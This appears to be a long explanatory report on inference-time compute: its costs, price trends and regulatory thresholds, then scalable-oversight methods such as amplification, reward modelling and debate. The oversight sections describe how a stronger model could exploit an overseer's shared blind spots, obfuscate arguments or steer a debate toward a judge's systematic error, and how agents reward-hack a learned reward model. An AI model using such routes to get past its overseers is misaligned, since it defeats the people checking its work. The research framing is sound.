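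Players thought longer when the benefit was larger. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when thinking could raise the chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it made no difference. They also thought longer when the first move that looked good was the best one but they had reason to doubt it. This is sensible because a player can't know beforehand that thinking won't change the choice.

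The relationship was stronger in better players, though Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. The relationship doesn't show that players spend the right amount of time. Howard (2023) tested this in *A Check for Rational Inattention* by comparing the benefit of a little more thought with the harm from having less time for later moves. For highly skilled players, the data were consistent with the two being equal. Weaker players thought for too long, especially when they were already short of time.

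When a player's clock ran low, the website warned them with a beep and a change in the clock's colour. Players then moved faster and made somewhat larger mistakes, which Howard interprets as a better use of their remaining time. Weaker players responded more to the warning. Both studies compare different players, so they can't show whether chess practice teaches people to manage their time or whether people who manage it well become stronger players.

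### Ability and allocation in measured results

When a model controls its own effort, a test with a larger budget measures both what the model can solve and how well it divides its tokens. If it spends a third of every budget on problems it can't solve, it needs about 1.5 times as many tokens to get the same score as an equally able model that skips them. If it spends all the extra tokens from a larger budget on one problem it can't solve, its score won't rise, even if it would have solved another problem with them.

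When reasoning models are compared by how many tokens they need to reach a given score, a newer model may need fewer because it is more capable, because it stops at better times, or both. Brown and colleagues' experiments largely avoid this ambiguity because the researchers gave every problem the same number of attempts. Likewise, if a model's score stays flat as computation increases, further computation may have no value, or the model may be using it in the wrong place.

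Evaluators could separate these effects by running the same model with the same total budget under three allocations: one the model chooses, an equal split, and one based on success rates measured beforehand. Comparing the scores would show how much they depend on allocation, and how much a better controller could raise them without retraining the model.

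## The price of extra search and its place in forecasts

A buyer who knows what a correct answer is worth can compare the value of extra search with its price. Costs usually grow much faster than accuracy, so the comparison matters most at large budgets.

### Why each gain costs more than the last

Developers often plot accuracy against compute or cost on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the compute or cost by the same factor. If the result is a rising straight line, each equal gain in accuracy takes a constant multiple of the compute or money that the previous gain took, even though the line looks like steady progress. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, points this out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). OpenAI's announcement of o1 used charts of this kind, and AISI's results on cyber tasks follow the same pattern.

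Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly with $1 of compute per question, 60% with $10 and 70% with $100. The last step adds $90 per question and raises accuracy by ten percentage points, so it pays only when a correct answer is worth more than $900 ($90/0.1). If the cost of reaching each level of accuracy fell 13-fold, that threshold would fall to about $69. The last row of the table assumes that the line stays straight.

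| Increase in budget | Gain in accuracy | Pays if a correct answer is worth more than | After a 13-fold fall in prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 to $10 | 10 points | $90 | $7 |
| $10 to $100 | 10 points | $900 | $69 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 10 points | $9,000 | $692 |

These figures apply when the buyer spends the full budget on every question and a wrong answer does no harm. If a wrong answer does $400 of damage, raising the budget from $10 to $100 pays off once a correct answer is worth $500, because each error it prevents also saves $400. A perfect verifier also lowers the threshold, because the search can stop as soon as it finds a correct answer. Only the 40% of questions still unsolved at $10 then need more compute, so the larger budget adds at most $36 per question on average and pays off if a correct answer is worth more than $360.

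On a straight line, the best budget is a fixed share of what a correct answer is worth. Let W be that worth, s the amount spent on a question, and b the gain in accuracy from a tenfold increase in spending. One more dollar raises accuracy by b/(s × ln 10), so the buyer should keep spending until W × b/(s × ln 10) falls to 1:

Best spending = W × b / ln 10

With b = 0.1, this is 4.3% of W, or about $43 for an answer worth $1,000. The formula doesn't include the price of compute, so cheaper compute needn't reduce what people spend on it. If prices fall 13-fold, the buyer should still spend $43, which then buys 13 times as much compute and raises accuracy by about 11 points.

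A straight line is also weak evidence of how good a search method is. Ord's essay for Forethought notes that Brown and colleagues' repeated attempts also produced fairly straight lines, roughly between 20% and 80% coverage. A steeper line or a higher plateau would be better evidence of progress. If the model in the example gained 20 points from each tenfold increase in spending, it would reach 70% with $10 instead of $100.

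### When an expensive answer is worth buying

Ord's example of an expensive result is OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. OpenAI's earlier model, o1, scored 32% at best, and o3 scored 88% a few months later. But at its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person could do the same task for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for these puzzles and published no comparison of the two models at equal cost.

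Ord expected the cost of a given result to fall about fourfold a year, which would close this thousandfold gap in about five years. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, the gap would close in about 2.7 years.

One reply to Ord is that some answers are worth very large sums. A company might gladly pay $3,000 to find a serious flaw in its software, though paying that for a children's puzzle makes no sense. A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* reads an OpenAI post as arguing more broadly that the costs of training and inference rise exponentially, but so does the value they deliver. If scores rise in a straight line as costs grow exponentially, this requires each further gain of ten points to be worth ten times as much as the last. That could happen where a small gain makes a system reliable enough to work unsupervised, but it is unlikely for most everyday questions.

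People can also reuse some results, such as proofs and software fixes. Once someone has published a proof, nobody else has to pay for the search that found it. If 10,000 people each gain 10 cents from the same answer, it is worth $1,000 in total, enough to justify the step from $10 to $100 in the example. Advice about one customer's bill is usually used only once, so that single use has to justify the cost of the search.

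Published costs from 2026 vary widely. GPT-5.6 Luna can answer graduate-level science questions with 75% accuracy for about $0.0004 each, while one of AISI's cyber runs costs $10. A run at that price is worth buying if it has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a break-in that would cost a company $1 million.

### How fast prices are falling

That science result comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Less than 18 months earlier, reaching the same accuracy with an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents a question, 725 times as much. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, the price of reaching a given score fell by 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year.

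Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance initially falls 75-fold a year, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors match it. In the worked example, the $900 would fall to $12 after a year at the faster rate and to $191 at the slower one.

Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

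*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with the cheapest model at each level of ability.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Price of a given score, five benchmarks | 13-fold |
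| Epoch AI | Cost of a given capability | 5- to 10-fold |
| Estimate cited in *The Price of Progress* | Cost of solving a problem, two mathematics tests | 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of running a combined index | 73-fold (median) |

The 73-fold figure depends heavily on the method. Weighting the trends by their precision gives 32,000-fold, mostly because o1 was expensive to run, and leaving out the ability level that includes o1 gives 27-fold.

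All these estimates rely on benchmarks, which may exaggerate how much cheaper useful work has become. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere. Prices can also fall because investors subsidise them. And a high score doesn't guarantee usable work. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard the organisation expects of employees on its own work tasks.

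### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

Reasoning models improve partly because of their training and partly because they write much more before answering. A developer pays for training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the gains due to reinforcement learning from those due to longer answers. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier version of Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. For each benchmark, he plotted Sonnet 3.7's accuracy against the number of tokens it generated and drew a line through the results. He used the line to estimate how accurate Sonnet 3.7 would be with as few tokens as the earlier model used. He attributed the difference between that estimate and the earlier model's score to reinforcement learning, and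 the rest of the gain to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens. In an earlier analysis, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to training. They compared the earlier model with Sonnet 3.7 with its extended reasoning off, but Sonnet 3.7 still wrote about twice as much. Ord's method accounts for this difference in length.

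The shares don't show what longer answers would have achieved without the training. Ord acknowledges that reinforcement learning taught the model to make use of longer reasoning. Wang and colleagues' Llama model, which had no such training, barely improved when they made it reason for longer. If the earlier Sonnet was similar, most of the 28 points on MATH required both the training and the extra tokens, so they can't be credited to either one alone. Ord's figures are better evidence about who pays for the gain, since users get most of it only if somebody pays for long answers.

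The data also cover only three benchmarks and one pair of models from a single company. A straight line can't continue up to 100%, but Ord reports that longer answers still account for the larger share when curved lines are used.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord makes the stronger claim that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI explains that the claim rests mainly on the two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement. In those charts, 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much.

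OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the charts contain only a few data points. A small difference in how one reads them changes the estimate a lot. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, gaining 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much training, less than half of Ord's 10,000-fold figure. Epoch AI adds that better algorithms can more than double the slope, and that developers have probably found some since o1. The claim that longer answers account for much of the gain therefore has better support than Ord's figure.

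### Who pays, and how long they wait

Suppose a better-trained model costs $50 million more to develop, and a cheaper model matches it by using 5 cents' worth of extra search on each question. Search costs less in total up to a billion questions, and the better-trained model costs less beyond that. This favours search for rare, difficult problems and training for a service that millions of people use every day.

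Inference also takes up chips that could be running other copies of the model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model can run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models. If each agent used 100 times as much computation, there would be about 20 million.

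The first systems to match people at a given job might therefore be few and expensive. Ord thinks this could give researchers and policymakers time to study them before they transform the economy. He also expects access to become less equal, since people who can pay for more search will get better answers. Someone who stole a model's weights would still have to pay for inference, which makes theft less attractive to those who want to run a large service, but not to those who need the model for only a few dangerous tasks.

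Some buyers care more about time than money. A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 2.8 hours to write a million tokens in one chain of reasoning. With enough chips, it could write the same million tokens in 100 seconds as 100 separate answers of 10,000 tokens each, but those answers couldn't build on one another. *Agents running in parallel get there faster* describes running several agents at once as an important new way to improve performance. Work that has to happen in sequence limits the speedup. If it makes up a fifth of a task, even an unlimited number of parallel agents can finish at most five times as fast.

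Running attempts in parallel also costs more than running them one at a time when a verifier could stop the search early. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the verifier is perfect, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of solving a problem. Running them one at a time and stopping at the first success takes 8.8 attempts on average, while running them all at once always takes 20. The buyer pays for about 11 extra attempts on average to get the answer sooner, which is worthwhile if a delay is costly enough.

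### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR lets agents work until their performance stops improving, so its headline results show what agents can do with a generous budget.

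Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of human work they replace. A human engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40. Costs rose steeply near the limit of each model's ability. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its performance began to level off, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of 1.5 hours. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that the METR trend is partly due to spending that can't keep growing, and that practical use will fall increasingly behind it.

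Ord notes that the costs for OpenAI's models may be too high because METR had estimated them from the price of o1. Dividing cost by time horizon can also overstate the hourly cost if the cost on the chart is a limit on spending per task, because that limit has to cover the longest tasks the agent completes. For example, an agent that finishes one-hour tasks for $2 and some eight-hour tasks for $16 needs a limit of $16. If its time horizon is two hours, dividing $16 by two gives $8 an hour, although the agent spent only $2 an hour on every task it finished.

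Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that rising costs per task aren't necessarily a problem, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them. If an older agent does a one-hour job for $6 and a newer one does a ten-hour job for $60, both cost 5% of what a human engineer would charge. If the ten-hour job costs $600 instead, the share is 50%, and another tenfold increase would make the agent more expensive than the engineer. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first, sustainable kind, but it illustrates the argument with invented data.

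### What a forecast has to specify

A forecast that AI will be able to do a month of an engineer's work by some date is incomplete without a budget. It could mean that one laboratory will be able to do this at enormous expense, or that any company will be able to buy the work for less than an engineer's salary. Suppose the first system to do the job costs 100 times as much as an engineer. If prices fall 13-fold a year, it will match the engineer's cost after 1.8 years, but if they fall 4.7-fold a year, it will take 3 years.

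Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by stating the budget behind each benchmark score and by tracking what models can do at a fixed price, such as $10 per task or a tenth of the human cost. If a new model scores higher only because it uses more compute, the best score rises while the score at $10 stays the same. A new model that matches last year's best result for a tenth of the cost raises the score at $10 without changing the best score. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can replicate a complex website for $50,000. With costs falling tenfold a year, the same job would cost $500 two years later, even if the best result didn't improve.

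Forecasts also depend on whether developers use the results of expensive searches to train the next model. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches, and so kept part of their benefit when it played without search. Ord reports that its final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, and the lower rating is still at a professional level. If a language model can learn in the same way, a developer could spend $100 on each of a million training problems, or $100 million in total, and later users would get some of the benefit without paying for the search.

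In October 2025, Ord wrote that no laboratory had yet been seen to use the full repeated cycle successfully with language models, though reports suggested that OpenAI had used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. Ruiloba Portilla finds that conditions have become more favourable. The cost of generating good examples is falling quickly, and models are shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size the Chinchilla rule recommends, which makes them cheaper to run. The public data can't show whether developers are completing the cycle. A forecast that treats the cost of search as permanent could therefore be too pessimistic, but there is little public evidence for assuming that search results will always improve the next model.

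### Laws based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act applies additional requirements to general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Ord argues that inference compute could undermine such thresholds. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times as much inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

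Ruiloba Portilla tested this idea for a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Scores levelled off as token budgets grew, so Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds are still useful but should allow for gains from inference.

The two sources give broadly similar estimates of how much extra inference it takes to make up for less training. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts on GPQA imply that offsetting a thousandfold cut in training would take about 3,000 times as many tokens, while the study's own stated rate implies about 16,000 times. Ord's figure of 10,000 lies between these. The sources differ on whether extra inference can offset a cut that large. The plateaus suggest that it usually can't, which is strong evidence against Ord's example as a general rule.

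But those plateaus don't apply to repeated attempts when each attempt is easy to check. In that case, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a millionfold increase in inference can make up for a thousandfold cut in training. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, that increase brings the cost to $10,000 per problem. Few people would pay this for everyday work, but it might not deter someone who needs only one dangerous result. Thresholds may therefore be less reliable for hacking, where a program can often test whether an attack works, than for biological weapons, where testing a design takes a laboratory.

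Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peak has grown over time on most of the benchmarks, but found no consistent change in how steeply scores rise with tokens. A threshold that leaves enough margin for today's search methods might therefore leave too little for later ones.

Regulators could respond by testing what a model can do with a large inference budget. Ord notes that the code of practice for the EU AI Act already requires developers to account for inference compute, and that the Act, unlike SB 53, lets regulators designate models by capability. Regulators could also set a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference compute, but this would complicate the rules.

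Compute used to generate training data already counts towards the EU threshold, but the obligations begin only when the developer places the model on the EU market. A company could use search to train a series of stronger models for internal use, and regulators might not learn of them until it released one. Ord therefore suggests requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

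## What amplifying a weaker overseer requires

An overseer can also use extra search to make up for being weaker than the model it checks. Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate, all proposed in 2018, describe ways to do this. All three resemble how DeepMind's game programs learn.

### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

AlphaZero is DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe how it learns in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. For any position, its network gives each move a probability, p, and predicts the final result, v. A tree search then runs the network many times and produces new probabilities, π, which are usually better. The program plays against itself using π until the game ends, and the rules determine the result,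 z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p, summed over the possible moves

Reducing the first part makes the network better at predicting who will win, and reducing the second brings its quick guesses closer to what the search found. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) applies the same idea to Hex, with a slow search as the expert and a fast network as its apprentice.

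In this cycle, the search is the amplification, and training the network to imitate it is called distillation. Distillation can preserve much of the benefit of search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero's network without search was rated only slightly lower than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. That version ran its search on 176 graphics chips.

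Most oversight has nothing like z, the game result that AlphaZero trains on. No rule determines whether a policy report is honest, for example. If AlphaZero's network overrates losing positions, it loses games, and training corrects it. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that search improves the network's moves only if its estimates of positions are accurate enough, so this correction is essential. A reader of Christiano's 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* commented that the network's predictions stay tied to reality because somebody eventually wins a game of Go. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense than amplification in general.

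### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) replace the tree search with a person who coordinates copies of the model. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself. If the question is which of two transit designs is better, one copy might estimate costs, another look for risks, and a third work out which passengers each design serves badly. The person decides how much each of these matters, so the model learns the person's values along with how to answer such questions.

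At first the copies answer at random, and the model can learn only what the person can do alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. If every question splits into ten smaller ones, six levels deep, the final model imitates a team that answers a million small questions.

Amplification works only if a person with several copies of a model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues say that ten copies working together need only be about 10% better than one, because the next round builds on the improvement.

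The experiments tested the method on five puzzles. In one, a fixed shuffle rearranges 64 items, and the model must work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find its place after 40 shuffles, the system splits the question into two parts, first where the item is after 20 shuffles, then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. The model learned the puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, with about twice as much computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

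These puzzles are easier than real oversight in two ways. A hand-written program did the splitting, so the results don't show whether people can split real tasks well. When the splitting reached a basic question, such as where a single shuffle moves an item, the system looked up the correct answer, whereas a team assessing a transit system has no table of correct answers to consult.

### Recursive reward modelling

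A reward model learns from a person's feedback to score an AI's work, and the AI trains on those scores. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposes using AI helpers to improve that feedback, and training the helpers in the same way on simpler tasks. For example, a person judging a fantasy novel written by an AI could use helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and track each character's development. The person's scores then train the AI novelist, which might later help to judge something harder.

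The extra computation is used to run the helpers. Each helper's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. Otherwise, the person would need further helpers as capable as the model being judged. The helpers must also cover every aspect that matters, because training may push unchecked aspects in arbitrary directions. Leike and colleagues show what can happen when a score is flawed. As an agent trained on an Atari game against a fixed reward model, its score from that model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed.

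### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees all the arguments for every destination, but if both debaters are strong, each picks the best reply, so a short exchange can settle a question that depends on a huge number of possible arguments.

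The extra computation goes into finding those replies. In a small test, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. Before each move, they searched through 10,000 simulated continuations. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with debate when the dishonest debater had to commit to one wrong digit at the start. Without that commitment, accuracy was 74.4%. The debaters also couldn't lie about a pixel, though they could make false claims if they argued in words.

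Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The debaters must also be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could make arguments its opponent can't answer. Using two copies of one model ensures this. The judge must be able to decide the last point in dispute correctly.

### When more copies help

The conditions for useful search apply to overseers too. Reading a long program many times helps only if the overseer has some chance of noticing a flaw in a single reading. Splitting the program into parts could create that chance if the flaw is visible within one part, but not if it comes from how the parts interact.

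The overseer must also recognise the right objection. If 0.1% of readings find the flaw and 5% produce a false alarm, a thousand readings give, on average, one correct warning and about 50 false alarms. Unless the overseer can tell the correct warning from the false alarms, it is limited by the precision ceiling.

Splitting a task also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose a judgement depends on 1,024 small questions, and a copy has a 99.9% chance of answering each one correctly. The chance that all the answers are right is only 36%. If three copies answer each question and vote, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 99.7%. If all copies make the same errors, it stays at 36%.

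Copies of one model are likely to share many errors, and a stronger model can search for them. Suppose an overseer catches 99% of flawed programs, and all of its copies miss the same 1%. A stronger model that can predict the verdicts and drafts 100 flawed programs has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. Adding copies of the overseer wouldn't change that. Training reinforces whatever work the overseer accepts, so it can have a similar effect even if the stronger model doesn't intend to deceive.

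### How much compute an overseer would need

Suppose that an overseer has to match the stronger model's ability at a task and that, as in Hex, 15 times as much inference compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute. An overseer trained with a thousandth of the compute then needs 15³ = 3,375 times as much inference compute to match one attempt the stronger model makes without search. If the stronger model uses 100 times as much compute to search, the overseer's requirement also rises 100-fold, to 337,500 times.

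| Overseer's training compute is smaller by a factor of | Inference compute to match one unsearched attempt | Inference compute if the stronger model searches with 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 times | 1,500 times |
| 100 | 225 times | 22,500 times |
| 1,000 | 3,375 times | 337,500 times |
| 10,000 | 50,625 times | about 5 million times |

If cost is proportional to compute, checking a 10-cent answer across a thousandfold gap would cost about $340, and checking one of AISI's $10 cyber runs would cost about $34,000. The gap in tokens is even larger because, under the Chinchilla rule, the overseer would have about 32 times fewer weights and use about 32 times less compute per token. To match a 10,000-token answer, it would write about a billion tokens. A single chain of reasoning that long would take four months at 100 tokens a second, so most of the work would have to run in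 parallel.

These figures are illustrations, because nobody has measured the exchange rate across such a large gap. At 15 to 1, the whole range of searches Jones tested makes up for only about a 200-fold difference in training compute. Each Hex agent's rating also levelled off, so an agent far enough behind might never catch up.

The true figure could be much higher or lower. Across a thousandfold gap, an exchange rate of 10 would require 1,000 times as much inference compute, and a rate of 100 would require a million times as much. Where search barely helps the weaker model, as on the hardest problems in Snell and colleagues' tests, no amount of inference compute might be enough.

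### Judging can be easier than producing

An overseer may not need to match the stronger model, because it only has to judge finished work. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating results is easier than producing them. For example, readers can often tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write either.

Computer science offers some support. Suppose a driver wants a round trip that visits 20 towns exactly once, using only existing roads. There are about 60 quadrillion possible routes, and every known method can become extremely slow as the number of towns grows. But checking a proposed route takes only 20 steps, one for each road. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form a class called NP, and those that are quick to solve form a class called P. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP aren't in P, though nobody has proved it.

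If judging work is easier than producing it, the overseer needs less extra inference compute. Suppose judging a piece of work is as hard for the overseer as producing it would be for a model with 100 times the overseer's training compute. A thousandfold gap in training compute then acts like a tenfold one, and the overseer needs 15 times as much inference compute instead of 3,375 times as much.

But the advantage depends on what the overseer judges. Leike and colleagues note it disappears for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "yes" means working out the answer. They argue it returns if the model must also explain its answer. An explanation helps most when it includes something the overseer can check, such as a route or a failing test.

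Overseers often need to know that something is absent. A single example can show that a program has a security hole, but showing that it has none means ruling out every possible hole. Likewise, one route proves that a round trip exists, but nobody knows a short way to prove in general that there isn't one. An overseer may therefore find it much easier to reject bad work than to approve good work.

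Some errors are also hard to see without redoing the work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that verification is much harder when a judge has to derive the solution independently than when it has to spot an error in one place. The assumption that judging is easier than doing the work therefore holds for many tasks, but it is weakest for a claim that a complex piece of work is safe.

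### Making the stronger model supply the evidence

An overseer can ask the stronger model to do much of the checking. The model could write a formal proof, supply tests for its program, or answer questions about its reasoning. If the proof is written in Lean, Lean checks it and the overseer only has to judge the theorem's statement, so the gap in ability between the two models hardly matters.

Computer scientists study this kind of arrangement as an interactive proof, in which a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, adapt it to neural networks. In a valid proof system, an honest prover can nearly always convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness), and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one (soundness). With many rounds of questions, the verifier can settle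 far more problems than it could from one written proof.

Soundness is difficult to achieve in training because it has to hold against every possible prover. A verifier trained on examples may be right 99% of the time and still always be fooled by one kind of trick, which a dishonest prover could then use every time. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore distinguish a verifier's average error from its worst-case error, and argue that the worst case is the better target when safety is critical.

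Written reasons are less reliable than formal proofs. A model that has to defend a wrong answer may choose its evidence to mislead, and the judge can ask only the questions it thinks of. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments in which judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

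A second copy of the stronger model can act as a critic, but the critic may also learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes limiting critics to 150 words or fewer to prevent this. The limit worked, but left critics less room to explain subtle errors. Learning to convince a judge of the true solution also appeared much harder for critics than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots.

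### How far debate can extend a judge's reach

Irving and colleagues prove that debate lets a judge limited to fairly quick computation correctly settle any question in a class called PSPACE, provided that both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the question, such as its square or cube, however long the calculation takes. Some of these problems would take the judge longer than the age of the universe to solve alone.

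Each round of argument extends what the judge can settle. Let H(q, x, y) mean that the judge sides with Alice on question q after she says x and Bob replies y. With perfect play, Alice wins a two-step debate exactly when:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true

The judge evaluates H for only one x and one y, although the result depends on every reply Bob could have made. Longer debates add alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE.

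Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, four of them below 8. That leaves three from 8 to 15, where there are really two, so Bob challenges that half. Alice says there is one from 8 to 11, which leaves two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges that range. She says there is one in each pair, 12 and 13, then 14 and 15, and Bob challenges the second pair. Since 14 is even, she has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

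Each round halves the range, so counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, takes about 100 rounds. The judge does some additions and checks whether a single number is prime. But in practice, an honest Alice must know the true count before the debate begins, and the theorem assumes that she can calculate it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes that assumption. It describes debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) again assumes debaters with unlimited ability, and shows how little the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has a billion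 elementary steps, the judge reads about 33 bits: 30 to find the step Bob chose and 3 to check it.

If these conditions hold, debate largely removes the need for the overseer to make up the 3,375-fold gap, because a copy of the stronger model does the searching and has an incentive to expose its opponent's errors. The honest debater must still be able to find the flaw, and the judge must be able to recognise it once the debate has narrowed down to it.

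The honest debater can fail even when it knows the answer. Suppose Alice gives a false argument with 1,000 plausible steps. Bob, the honest debater, can tell that the conclusion is wrong but not which step contains the error. If he picks a step at random, he has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. To the judge, this looks just like a debate in which Alice's argument is sound and Bob is bluffing. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits Barnes and Christiano with identifying it in 2020.

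*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of finding the faulty one. Alice can win with a true claim if she finds a stable way to break it up, meaning that the conclusion remains likely even when Bob is unsure about individual parts. For a program, that could mean providing enough reliable tests that no single one is decisive. If she can't find a stable breakdown, the protocol rejects her argument. This is cautious, but it may reject correct work that nobody can explain in this way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees under a stronger notion of equilibrium, in which the honest strategy is best whatever the opponent does.

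The judge must still be reliable, but its average accuracy matters less than whether a debater can steer the dispute towards a mistake the judge will miss. Suppose a judge assesses 99.9% of the steps in a computation correctly but always accepts one particular kind of mistake. A dishonest Alice can make that kind of mistake, and the judge will side with her even when Bob points it out.

Irving and colleagues raise similar concerns about people. A judge may hold on to a false belief despite a debater's arguments against it, or may not understand the concepts that the argument depends on. Debate also follows only one line of argument, which works well when the considerations add up, as with primes, but perhaps less well when a judge has to weigh many kinds of evidence together. The complexity result gives good reason to think that debate can help a judge decide questions it couldn't answer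 alone, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular person or model judges well enough.

### Keeping each gap small

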